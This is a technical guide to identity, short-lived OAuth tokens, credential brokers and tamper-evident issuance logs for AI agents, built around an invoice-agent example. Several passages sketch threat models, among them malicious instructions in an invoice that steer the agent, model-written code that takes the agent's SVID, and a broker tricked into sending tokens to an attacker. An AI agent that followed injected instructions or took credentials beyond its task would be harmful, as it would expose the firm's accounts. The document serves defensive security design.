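An agent often acts on someone's behalf, but a workload credential identifies only the agent. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent joining a campus network on behalf of Alice, who works in research and development. The network can verify the agent but not its connection to Alice, so it may treat the agent as a guest. The paper proposes a dual-identity credential containing the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner. The owner can sign the agent's request before it goes to the issuer, inspect requests at a gateway, or answer a challenge from the issuer.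 However, a rogue agent may persuade its owner to sign, and an attacker who takes over the gateway can forge approvals for every agent behind it.

Proponents of AIMS reply that an OAuth access token already names both the agent, in its `client_id` field, and the user, in its `sub` field. This seems the better design for services that accept access tokens, because an agent that works for 300 employees keeps one identity and exchanges it for a different token for each person. But it doesn't work for the campus login in Ni and Liu's example, which relies on a certificate and has no place for an access token.

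Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and a few handovers, and do not adequately express authority that agents pass on to other agents. Kasselman and colleagues point to OAuth extensions for crossing domains. Sheffer supports the draft but found it unclear how limits on access would still apply after some of the exchanges it describes.

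**Changing models and prompts.** The invoice agent would keep its name after an overnight change to its system prompt, or even a change of model. Kasselman and colleagues would address this through checks made when a credential is issued or renewed, which may cover the software, its configuration and where it runs. But the draft requires no particular check, so a deployment could comply by checking only a user account and a file path. For high-risk settings, Sheffer suggested also attaching fresh evidence to individual messages.

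Solving this requires evidence, which a new kind of identity would not provide by itself. The firm can measure its own prompt files, but only the model provider can show which version of a hosted model answered a request.

Some agents start sub-agents to handle part of a job. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator that started them, so a relying party sees every request as coming from the orchestrator. One participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession, and another suggested that OAuth features could prevent the sharing.

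Those replies work when the sub-agent runs elsewhere and has no access to the orchestrator's key. A sub-agent inside the orchestrator's process doesn't need a copy of that key, because the harness signs for both. DataRobot, which sells agent software, says in *What a first-class agent identity actually is* that workload identity is sufficient when each agent corresponds to one workload, a registry lists the agents, and identities survive restarts. It says these conditions often fail, for example when sub-agents have no workload of their own to attest. A firm can give each sub-agent with serious permissions its own workload by running it as a separate process with its own registration entry. For a sub-agent that only summarises a document, a line in the harness's log is probably enough.

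**Rented agents.** Sheffer thought the workload model fitted software that an organisation builds and runs itself, but fitted outside vendors' agents much less well. If the firm rents a travel-booking agent, it cannot install a node agent on the vendor's machines or check what runs there. It can at least give the rented agent separate accounts and record their use, but it has to take the vendor's word for which program is using them. At the July meeting, another participant doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count.

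The working group adopted the draft despite these objections, and it looks like the right starting point for agents that a firm runs itself. The operator can record the delegating user, the prompt version and the sub-agent against a workload's name. Those details are hard to trust if the workload has no reliable name.

### How the identity system fails

Several failures follow from the way SPIRE divides its work, and in most of them the SVID is perfectly genuine.

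Selectors can be too broad. Suppose an administrator removes the file path from the invoice agent's entry because the path changes with each release, which keeps breaking the agent. Any process under user account 1207 can now obtain the agent's identity, including code written by the model if the harness runs that code under its own account. The code calls the same local interface as the harness and receives the SVID with its private key. Keeping the path selector would not help if the harness were a Python program, because the kernel would report the path of the Python interpreter, which also runs the model's scripts.

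The relying party cannot detect this from the SVID. The node agent's logs can reveal it if they record the process behind each call, since two different programs would appear under one name. The operator can also test for it in advance by running a harmless script under the harness's account and checking that the node agent refuses it. SPIFFE assumes that workloads are isolated well enough that one cannot steal another's credentials, and it leaves that isolation to the operator. Model-written code should therefore run in a sandbox that cannot reach the Workload API. Bu also proposes letting the component that holds the keys reject requests from the model's side.

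An administrator or intruder who controls the machine's kernel can make any program look like the harness, because the node agent relies on the kernel to identify its callers. They can also read private keys from memory. The node agent caches an SVID for every entry its machine may serve, so if six agents are registered on the machine, they get all six identities, including those of agents that are not running.

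The SPIRE server's records would look normal, because the node agent would keep requesting renewals on schedule. Signs of the intrusion are more likely to appear elsewhere, such as a login from an unfamiliar network address or a ledger request at three in the morning with no matching entry in the harness's log. An intruder who controls the machine can also edit that log, so the firm should copy each entry to another machine as the harness writes it. Short key lifetimes help once the intruder has left, because stolen keys soon stop working, but an intruder who stays gets each new key. Running fewer agents on each machine limits the damage either way.

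A compromised SPIRE server is the worst case because it puts every name in the trust domain at risk. An intruder might add a registration entry that gives the invoice agent's name to another program. The firm can catch this by comparing the registry with an approved copy held elsewhere, if it does so before the intruder deletes the entry. An intruder who copies the signing key can create valid SVIDs on another computer without using the registry or leaving any record on the server.

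Relying parties would accept these forged SVIDs. The firm would discover the forgery only when somebody noticed that the accounting system had accepted a certificate whose serial number was missing from the server's issuance records. It would then have to replace the root keys in every relying party and reissue every identity. Separate trust domains limit the damage, because a key stolen from the test lab's server cannot sign a production name that a careful relying party will accept.

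### What an SVID does not establish

An SVID shows that an authority in the trust domain signed a name, an expiry time and, in the key-bound forms, a public key. If the registration entry was correct and nobody had tampered with the machine or the server, the relying party can also infer that a process with the registered properties obtained the SVID.

None of this covers the agent's other credentials. The invoice agent's SVID would be the same with or without the payment key and the supplier's portal password. SPIRE's selectors describe the process by attributes such as its user account and file path, which don't change when the process reads a password in an email.

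An SVID also doesn't show whether the agent is behaving as its operator intended. When malicious instructions in an invoice steer the model, the same harness keeps running from the same file on the same machine, so it passes workload attestation again and the node agent gives it a new SVID before the old one expires.

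## Issuing short-lived tokens with narrow scopes

An SVID proves the invoice agent's identity but does not by itself grant access to the mailbox or the ledger. The agent uses its SVID to obtain access tokens, and for each token the authorization server decides which service should accept it, what it permits and when it expires. Those decisions limit what a thief gains by copying the token and determine what an auditor can later learn from it.

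### From an identity to an access token

Suppose that at ten o'clock on 12 March a clerk named Maria asks the invoice agent to check an invoice against its purchase order. The agent should read the order with Maria's permission but under its own name. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request for such cases, better known by its number, RFC 8693. For Maria's request, it would work like this:

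1. Maria logs in through her browser and approves the agent's access. The authorization server gives the harness a token that represents her.
2. The harness connects to the authorization server again and authenticates with its SVID. Kasselman and colleagues rule out long-lived client secrets at this step.
3. The harness sends Maria's token (`subject_token`), a token for itself (`actor_token`), the service it wants to use (`audience` or `resource`) and the permission it wants (`scope`).
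4. The server validates both tokens, applies its policy and returns a new token. The request has no field for a lifetime, so the server chooses one and reports it in seconds.
5. The harness presents the new token to the accounting system, which checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope before it answers.

Skipping the check in step 2 is a serious vulnerability, because anyone who steals Maria's token can then exchange it for others. An exchange also leaves her original token valid, so the harness then holds two working tokens. A count of its tokens should include the older, broader one.

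A harness can also request more access than it needs, because the server treats a request as covering every listed scope at every listed service. If a harness needs to read the mailbox and post to the ledger, and asks for both in one request, it is requesting four permissions, to read and to post at each service. Two separate requests would get it only the two it needs.

Decoded, the token that reaches the accounting system might look like this:

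```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://ledger.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "client_id": "spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent/copy/07",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent/copy/07"
  },
  "scope": "purchase-orders:read",
  "iat": 1773309600,
  "exp": 1773309900,
  "jti": "7c1e-0412",
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "k3Fv...9Qw" }
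}
```

| Field | What an auditor learns from it |
|---|---|
| `iss` | Which server issued the token |
| `aud` | Which service should accept it |
| `sub` (subject) | Whose permission the agent used |
| `act` (actor) and `client_id` | Which program used that permission |
| `scope` | What the token permits |
| `iat` and `exp` | When it was new (10:00) and when it expires (10:05) |
| `jti` | A unique identifier that logs can record in place of the token |
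| `cnf` (confirmation) | Which certificate or key the presenter must prove it controls |

The `act` field identifies the agent separately from Maria. If the harness leaves out `actor_token`, the server cannot express delegation and can only issue what Jones and colleagues call an impersonation token. Their example contains the user's name and nothing about the program. If the agent then read 400 purchase orders on malicious instructions, the accounting system's log would show Maria reading them. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the server may leave out the actor, so the operator should configure the server to include the actor whenever the client is an agent.

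An auditor also has to know which convention the issuer follows. In a demonstration system, Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of RFC 8693. A query written for one system would return wrong results on the other without raising an error. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent profile for representing the actor across token types and proposes one. Until the industry settles on a profile, the operator should write its convention into the access policy.

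Longer delegation chains provide weaker evidence. If the invoice agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent's token can contain nested `act` fields, with the current actor outermost and earlier actors inside. The accounting system must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields; the earlier names are informational. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no interoperable rules for validating that history. An auditor who reads it is therefore trusting each server that copied it forward.

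### Tokens for one transaction

An access token usually works for many requests, so an attacker can reuse a leaked one. A bank's payment service may consist of a dozen smaller programs, and if they pass the agent's access token along, any of them can leak it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a crash dump and reuses it with a larger payment amount.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses this with a second exchange. The bank's public-facing program accepts the access token, then sends it and details of the request to an internal token service, which returns a signed transaction token. This token records the caller's identity and details such as the amount, and any change to them invalidates the signature. Each program that handles the request after that uses the transaction token to authorize its part of the work. The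 tokens are expected to last minutes or less. As of August 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft, but it was not yet a published standard.

The protection starts when a request enters the bank's trust domain and ends when it leaves. It doesn't help if the agent asked for the wrong amount in the first place. The token service may also let a transaction token outlive the access token it was based on, so an investigator has to add the two lifetimes to find the last moment a stolen token could have done damage.

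### Binding a token to a key

Token exchange alone doesn't protect a token from copying. In the example from Jones and colleagues, the server returns an ordinary bearer token that is valid for one minute. The server has to bind the token to a key separately, and OAuth has two common ways to do this.

With mutual TLS, the server puts a hash of the agent's certificate into the token's `cnf` field. When the harness connects, the accounting system compares that hash with the certificate on the connection, so a thief who has only the token is rejected. Certificate renewal can cause trouble because a token that contains the old certificate's hash stops working once the harness reconnects with a new one. The certificates in Red Hat's demonstration last an hour. With five-minute tokens, the harness just requests another, but a day-long token would fail repeatedly, and somebody would be tempted to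 switch off the check.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works at the level of the request. The harness creates a key pair, and the server puts a hash of the public key into the token. With each request, the harness sends a signed proof that includes the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. DPoP still works through a proxy that ends the TLS connection, as long as the proxy passes on the proof and the accounting system checks it against the right address. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so a compromised proxy could still change a payee. If that matters, the firm also needs signatures over the content.

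Mutual TLS is simpler for an agent that already has an X.509-SVID and a direct connection. DPoP is the better choice behind a proxy.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

The AIMS draft bars the model from accessing credentials so that it cannot misuse or leak them. A system prompt rule against revealing tokens is not enough, because the model may not follow it. Any credential in the model's context can also reappear in an email, in the arguments of a tool call or in a stored transcript. A five-minute token in last month's transcript will have expired, but an API key there may still work.

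With a broker, or gateway, the model doesn't need to receive any credentials. Suppose the model outputs a request for purchase order 4471. The harness sends the request to the broker without a token for the ledger, and the broker checks the harness's SVID. The broker then obtains a token for that agent, user and service, attaches it to the request and forwards the request to the ledger. The reply goes back through the broker, which should remove any credential that the service echoes.

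The broker's position affects how well it protects credentials. Red Hat's broker runs as a sidecar, a helper program next to the agent's service. It intercepts each incoming request, exchanges the user's login token for one with the delegation details, and passes the new token to the agent's service, which forwards it to the document service. The developers write no exchange code, but the agent's process still receives a usable token. Anthropic's proxy gives stronger protection because it attaches credentials to outgoing requests, so the harness never receives them.

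A broker must also check where each request is going. If it attaches the ledger token to requests for any address the model supplies, an attacker can use a malicious invoice to have the token sent to their own server. The broker should also refuse requests outside the agent's policy. Otherwise, a manipulated agent can still carry out harmful actions by requesting each one through the broker. The broker is also an attractive target, since an intruder who controls it can use the credentials of every agent behind it.

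### What expiry does to a thief

If a thief copies a credential at a uniformly random moment in its validity period L, the time left before it expires averages L/2. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token, a 25,920-fold difference.

The gap is even wider when credentials are found late. If a crash report captures both and an attacker reads it a week later, the token has expired. The key still works unless the crash happened in the last seven days of its 90-day lifetime, so the attacker has a 92% chance (83/90) of finding a working key.

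A thief who can choose when to steal a token gets more than the average time to use it. For example, malware that copies a bearer token as it arrives can use it for the full five minutes.

None of this limits the agent itself, which keeps its access until somebody withdraws its right to renew its tokens, whether or not malicious instructions are steering it. Even then, access does not end immediately. Suppose a thief has copied an agent's private key and a certificate with an hour left, and the firm only stops renewing the certificate. The thief can request a five-minute access token in the last minute of that hour, and the bank can exchange it for a two-minute transaction token just before it expires. The thief could therefore do damage for up to 67 minutes after the firm acted. The firm can shorten this period by also telling the authorization server to refuse the agent's requests.

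Refresh tokens can undo the benefit of short-lived access tokens. A refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without involving the user, and it usually lasts much longer than they do. A thief who steals a 90-day refresh token has 45 days of access on average, unless the server also makes the client authenticate each time. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue refresh tokens in a typical exchange, and reserve them for cases such as work that continues after the user has gone. For overnight batches, it would be better to give the agent a narrow permission of its own, because a log that shows Maria reading purchase orders at three in the morning is misleading, even if she approved the access earlier.

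### Choosing a lifetime

A drawback of shorter lifetimes is that the agent depends more on the issuer. The figures below are for one agent that needs continuous access and replaces each token as it expires.

| Lifetime | Average time left for a thief | Tokens per day | If the issuer fails, the agent stops within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 288 | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 24 | 1 hour |
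| 24 hours | 12 hours | 1 | 24 hours |
| 90 days | 45 days | 1 every 90 days | 90 days |

Request load is rarely the deciding factor for a single firm. Twenty copies of the invoice agent with two five-minute tokens each would make 11,520 requests a day, or eight a minute. A provider that runs 10,000 agents with three such tokens each would need to issue 100 a second, which takes some planning but is not unusual.

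Outages are the harder problem, because a ten-minute fault at the authorization server stops every agent in the firm if tokens last five minutes. Renewing early helps, since an agent that replaces its hourly token every 30 minutes can keep working through a fault of up to half an hour. However, this doubles the number of requests and gives a thief who copies the token currently in use an average of 45 minutes to use it, instead of 30.

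It seems reasonable to start with five-minute lifetimes for tokens that can make payments or create credentials, and one-hour lifetimes for read-only tokens. If an outage stops payments, the firm can at least send them later.

### From scopes to exact actions

A scope is usually a coarse label whose meaning depends on the service. For example, `payments:create` permits both a £40 payment to a regular supplier and a £9,000 payment to a stranger. A narrower grant could specify the payee, amount and account. But the authorization server can't grant exact arguments until they are known, and an agent typically finds out what it needs as it works. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the agent's task into access requests, but their draft doesn't describe how. A sensible compromise is to grant coarse scopes for reading and ask for exact arguments before the agent does anything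 irreversible.

Such an action often needs a person's approval. Under the AIMS draft, a click in the agent's interface doesn't count as authorization until the authorization server issues a matching grant. The harness displays that interface, so a compromised harness could show Maria one payment and send another, and the bank would have no evidence of what she saw. The draft suggests having the authorization server contact the user directly through a protocol called CIBA, for example with a phone notification. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises mid-task.

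*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes having the service start the authorization process instead. When the agent requests a payment, the bank refuses and returns a signed description of the exact operation. The agent passes this description to the authorization server and may not alter it or replace it with its own summary. The server verifies the bank's signature, decides who must approve, obtains the approval and issues a transaction token, which the agent presents when it retries the payment. In the draft's example, the description covers a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd, gives the agent's SPIFFE ID as the actor and expires after five minutes. The token must contain the same transaction identifier as the description, so an auditor can match an approval to a payment without guessing from timestamps.

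This is still one person's proposal, and the fields in its example include the payee's name but not the account number. That matters for invoices because a common fraud keeps a real supplier's name and changes only the bank details. A person who approved that description would have no way to notice the change. The bank should include the account number and mark it when it is new.

Approving 150 invoices a day at 30 seconds each would also take somebody an hour and a quarter, and they would probably stop reading the requests within two weeks. Asking only above a threshold such as £1,000 keeps requests rare, but the bank then also needs to cap the daily total, or an attacker can split one large payment into many small ones.

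### Revoking a token early

Suppose Maria's manager suspends her account at 10:02. The accounting system will still accept the agent's token until 10:05, because it checks tokens on its own with the issuer's public key. Suspending her account also may not cancel tokens that came from an exchange, since Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation.

The firm can close the gap by having the accounting system check each token it receives with the authorization server, a step called introspection. A cancelled token then stops working immediately. The authorization server also receives every introspection request, which gives it a partial record of token use. However, each check adds a request, and the accounting system cannot serve anyone while the authorization server is down.

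Revocation signals avoid most of those extra requests. Under the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, services send each other notices such as "session revoked" or "token replay suspected". Kasselman and colleagues require a service that receives a notice to stop using the affected tokens and cached decisions without undue delay, but they make subscribing optional. An accounting system that never subscribed can therefore comply fully and still accept the token.

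Waiting for expiry is usually good enough for read-only tokens that last five minutes. For payment tokens, the bank should check with the issuer each time one is used, because five minutes is long enough to empty an account.

### Static keys in agent tools

Many agent tools still don't work this way. The best data covers servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that provides the tools and often needs its own credentials to reach the service behind them.

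*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined which credentials those servers require. The team at Astrix, a security company, collected 5,205 open-source repositories and had a language model classify each one's README file, the introductory page for users. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials that the model could not identify. Of the servers it could sort, roughly 86% used static credentials. A README can be out of date, the sample favoured popular repositories, and Astrix sells a product for this problem, so the result is better evidence of a large majority than of an exact percentage.

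A later study looked at the other side of the server, where agents connect. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet and tested how each one authenticated its clients.

| Authentication required from clients | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
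| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The two studies sampled different servers and measured different connections, so their figures of 53% and 29% don't show a fall in the use of static keys. A server can require OAuth from the agent while using a static key for the service behind it. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database that let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records.

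*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of the 414 internet-facing servers it audited (91.8%) had no OAuth, compared with just under 70% in the larger study. Some of the audited servers with static tokens used predictable or empty values, which amounts to no authentication. The difference between the studies probably comes from how each team found its servers, and neither sample includes servers inside company networks.

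Adopting OAuth doesn't guarantee a sound system either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, mostly in the feature that lets new clients register themselves automatically. OAuth servers in general may be better than this suggests, because all 119 offered that feature and the team had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise controls.

Static keys persist partly because the agent's developer often has no alternative. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services people want to connect don't support OAuth, so the tools ask for an API key. Large vendors also allow static keys. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot can run on a long-lived API key, which an administrator uploads to Microsoft's servers. Red Hat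 uses the term "last mile" for the general problem that a storage service or code repository may not accept an agent's token, even if the token is perfectly scoped.

Moving the key into a vault only partly helps. Astrix released a tool that fetches a server's key from a vault at start-up and puts it into the server's environment variables. This removes the key from configuration files, but Skverer acknowledges that the key's scope is just as broad and its lifetime just as long. Any code that can read the server's environment can still copy the key.

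The firm in the invoice example can't make its bank issue five-minute tokens. It can ask for a separate payment key for the agent, with the lowest limit the bank offers, and keep that key in a broker. Replacing the key every week would cut the average time a thief could use a stolen copy from 45 days to three and a half. The first replacement would also disable the forgotten copy in the old configuration file. Any other program using that copy would stop working, and the firm would learn that the program existed.

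## Recording every issuance in an append-only log

The authorization server gives each copy of the invoice agent a new token every few minutes and probably records each token in a database. An administrator can hide a token by deleting its row, and an auditor a month later has no way to notice. With a tamper-evident log, anyone who saved a short summary of the log beforehand can detect the deletion, although the log doesn't prevent it.

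### Hash chains

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain, in which the issuer hashes each new entry together with the previous result. With ‖ meaning "joined end to end":

- c(1) = hash(entry 1)
- c(n) = hash(c(n−1) ‖ hash(entry n))

Suppose the log has eight entries and an auditor has saved c(8), the last hash in the chain, which is 32 bytes long with the common hash function SHA-256. An administrator then edits entry 3 so that a token for making payments looks like one for reading invoices. The edit changes c(3), which changes c(4), and so on up to c(8). When the auditor recomputes the chain from the edited entries, the result no longer matches the saved value.

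The auditor has to keep c(8) somewhere the administrator can't reach. Otherwise the administrator can edit entry 3, recompute the whole chain and replace the saved value too. The auditor also needs to save new values regularly, because someone who has only c(8) can't tell that entries 9 and 10 ever existed.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. It also surveys the agent records of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and finds that none of the companies signs or chains records of individual model calls. AWS CloudTrail comes closest, producing signed files of hashes that cover calls to Amazon's cloud services.

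A chain is an inefficient way to prove that the log contains a particular entry. To show that entry 3 is in a chain of a million, the operator has to supply the hashes of the 999,997 entries after it, about 32 megabytes. An accounting system can't download that much each time an agent presents a token.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

The web solved this problem for website certificates. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, describe public logs that let a site's owner notice when a certificate authority issues a certificate for the site to somebody else. The logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, keep the same structure. There are two rules:

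- leaf hash = hash(00 ‖ entry)
- node hash = hash(01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Without the prefixes 00 and 01, an operator could forge an entry by joining the two hashes below any node, since the hash of the resulting 64 bytes would equal that node.

A tree of eight tokens looks like this, with h3 as the leaf hash of entry 3 and n3-4 as the node above entries 3 and 4:

```
                    root
              /              \
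          n1-4                n5-8
         /    \              /    \
     n1-2      n3-4      n5-6      n7-8
     /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Entry 3 is the token that lets the invoice agent read purchase orders for Maria. To prove that it is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: h4, n1-2 and n5-8. The accounting system, which already has the entry and the root, then does the following:

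1. It computes h3 = hash(00 ‖ entry 3).
2. It computes n3-4 = hash(01 ‖ h3 ‖ h4).
3. It computes n1-4 = hash(01 ‖ n1-2 ‖ n3-4).
4. It computes hash(01 ‖ n1-4 ‖ n5-8) and compares the result with the root.

If the results match, entry 3 is in the tree. The three hashes are an inclusion proof, which the accounting system can check without seeing any other entry. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof.

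| Entries in the log | Hashes in a proof, at most | Size with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 8.64 million | 24 | 768 bytes |
| 3.15 billion | 32 | 1,024 bytes |

The number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. The tree always splits at the largest power of two below the total, so a seven-entry tree has four entries on the left and three on the right. Some entries then have shorter proofs, such as the seventh, which needs only two hashes.

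### Signed tree heads and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof is only as reliable as the root it is checked against. The log therefore publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and a timestamp. The signature prevents the operator from later denying that the log had that root at that size.

Each new entry changes the root, so an auditor also needs to know whether a new tree still contains everything in the old one. Suppose the auditor saved the tree head, with root n1-4, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends one hash, n5-8. The auditor computes hash(01 ‖ n1-4 ‖ n5-8), using the saved value of n1-4, and compares it with the new root. A match shows that the first four entries are the same and in the same order.

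This single hash is a consistency proof. If an operator had changed entry 2, n1-4 would have changed too. The operator would then need some other value that produced the new root when hashed with the old n1-4, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

One hash is enough here because the first four entries fill exactly half of the new tree. An auditor who saved the head at six entries needs the three hashes n1-4, n5-6 and n7-8. Combining n1-4 with n5-6 reproduces the old root, and adding n7-8 gives the new one. This check never takes more than 21 hashes in a log of a million entries.

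These proofs cover only integrity. An operator could still keep two trees and show each to a different reader, so independent witnesses need to compare tree heads. The entries may also be false. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that anyone who controls NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

### What to record about each credential

The purchase-order token from 12 March could have this entry:

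| Field | Example | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Credential identifier | `7c1e-0412` | Which request in the accounting system's records used this token |
| Credential hash | `a90f...` | Whether a token from a crash report is one the issuer recorded |
| Agent | `/finance/invoice-agent/copy/07` | Which copy received the token |
| Subject | Maria | Whose permission the agent used |
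| Scope | `purchase-orders:read` | Whether the access policy allowed it |
| Audience | The accounting system | Which service's records to check next |
| Validity | 10:00 to 10:05 | Whether the token still worked at a given moment |
| Attestation result | Process check passed at 09:31; prompt hash `5be0...` | What the issuer knew about the agent's software |
| Parent credentials | Maria's login token; the agent's SVID | Which credentials led to this one |

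Like any credential log, this one omits the token itself. An identifier is enough to match an issuance to a use, but it doesn't help an investigator who finds a token in an unreadable format or suspects that somebody has altered it. If the log also records a hash of the token, the investigator can hash the whole token and search for the result.

The attestation field should specify what the issuer checked, since "passed" could mean anything from confirming a user account to fully reviewing the agent's configuration. If the log includes prompt hashes, a firm that discovers someone inserted malicious instructions into one version of the system prompt can list every token that agents received while running that version.

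If a thief copied Maria's login token at 09:50, an investigator can use the parent fields to find every token that came from it. This is like counting reachable holdings, except that it finds the credentials the issuer actually created. The parent field can also expose tokens that came from a credential outside the logged system, because their parents have no entry in the log.

The log should also record which version of the access policy the issuer applied, because an auditor who tests a token issued in March against June's policy may report violations that never happened.

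Nobody can edit an entry in an append-only log, so the issuer has to record a correction or a revocation as a new entry that identifies the old one. Software that reads only the issuance entry would treat a cancelled token as valid until 10:05.

Every program that hashes an entry must encode it in exactly the same way. In *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)*, a proposal for logging agent credentials, Burls (2026) expects field order to be the most likely cause of failure. The format sorts field names by their encoded form, which puts the scopes last of six fields, whereas alphabetical order puts them second. A program that sorted alphabetically would describe the same credential but get a different hash, and the proof would fail. Changing the order of the scopes within their field would also change the hash.

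### Why browsers make the web's log work

A log of certificates is of little use if a dishonest certificate authority can leave a certificate out. Web browsers prevent this by refusing unlogged certificates.

When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. The 2013 specification by Laurie and colleagues requires browsers to reject any certificate without a valid timestamp. Chrome requires timestamps from two different logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. An unlogged certificate doesn't work in Chrome, so hardly any website would want one, but Chrome doesn't treat issuing one as misconduct.

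Logging does not prevent a certificate from being wrongly issued. A valid timestamp means that the site's owner has had some time to notice the certificate and ask for its revocation, but the owner may never have checked the log.

Chrome's enforcement also has exceptions. Company administrators can switch it off for some certificates, and a copy of Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it hasn't received a new list of approved logs in 70 days. The time limit keeps old browsers from rejecting certificates that rely on newer logs.

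A credential log for agents likewise needs services to refuse credentials that lack proof of logging. Otherwise, an intruder with the authorization server's signing key can forge ledger tokens that never appear in the log, as with forged SVIDs. If the accounting system requires that proof, the intruder must either submit each forged token to the log, where an investigator can find it, or steal the log's key as well. The two keys should therefore be on different machines, preferably managed by different teams.

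The token has to include its proof of logging, which creates a puzzle, because the log can't hash a token that already contains the log's reply. The web handles this with a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate except for the timestamp. For agents, the steps could be:

1. The authorization server prepares the token's contents, including a long random identifier, and sends their hash and the rest of the entry to the log.
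2. The log adds the entry and returns a receipt, made up of an inclusion proof and a signed tree head.
3. The authorization server puts the receipt into the token, signs the result and gives it to the agent.
4. The accounting system removes the receipt, hashes the remaining contents, checks the proof and refuses the token if anything is missing or doesn't match.

Here the credential hash covers the contents without the receipt, so an investigator with a leaked token must remove the receipt before hashing the token and searching the log for that hash. The accounting system also needs the rest of the log entry to rebuild the leaf, unless the log stores those details elsewhere and puts only their hash in the tree.

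Logging a token before issuing it may leave an entry for a token that the server never finished issuing. For web certificates, Laurie and colleagues treat a precertificate as a commitment to issue the certificate, and they count a wrongful precertificate as a wrongful certificate. The same rule suits agents, because otherwise an issuer could explain away any embarrassing entry as a token it never sent.

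The receipt for a short-lived token should contain an inclusion proof instead of a promise. Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency sets no limit on how long a log may take to add a certificate. With a maximum delay of one hour, a five-minute token could expire 55 minutes before the log had to include it. If issuance waits for the proof, a log outage also stops new tokens, so a firm that depends on its agents should run a second log.

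In the invoice example, the firm could enforce this rule for the certificate, the mailbox token and the ledger token by having its authorization server, mail service and accounting system refuse credentials without a receipt. The bank and the model provider would still accept any valid key. A gateway could block the agent's own unlogged requests to the bank, but a thief with a copy of the payment key would bypass it by connecting from elsewhere. On the web, a browser maker can impose logging on every public certificate authority. Agents have no equivalent of the browser, so each service's operator has to decide whether to require it.

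### How many entries to expect

For the provider with 10,000 agents, each holding three tokens that are reissued every five minutes (288 times a day), the log would receive 10,000 × 3 × 288 = 8.64 million entries a day, or 100 a second.

The provider's roughly 8.6 million entries a day are slightly more than the web's certificate logs received in one measurement. *Credential Issuance Transparency*, a proposal for logging people's identity credentials, cites Bingyu Li and colleagues' figure of 7.78 million new certificate records a day. Those records averaged nearly six kilobytes each, for a daily total of 44 gigabytes. At 500 bytes per entry, the provider's log would grow by 4.3 gigabytes a day, or about 1.6 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

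Logging software may still be too slow to keep up with issuance. In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric, which logs whole agent runs, accepted at most 61.6 submissions a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes the limit to worker processes that handled submissions one at a time. A credential entry is much smaller than a record of a run, but an operator should test the log at full load before making every token depend on it.

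The provider could reduce the volume by logging grants instead. A grant is the authorization server's decision that an agent may obtain tokens with a certain scope at a certain service for a limited time, such as until midnight. The issuer could also use batch issuance, putting all the credentials from a short period into one tree and signing only the root.

| Method | Entries a day | Signatures a day for logged credentials or grants | What an auditor loses |
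|---|---|---|---|
| Log each token | 8.64 million | 8.64 million | Nothing about issuance |
| Log each daily grant | 30,000 | 30,000 | Which tokens the agent obtained, and when |
| Issue in one-minute batches | 8.64 million | 1,440 | The exact order of events within a minute, unless each entry has its own time |

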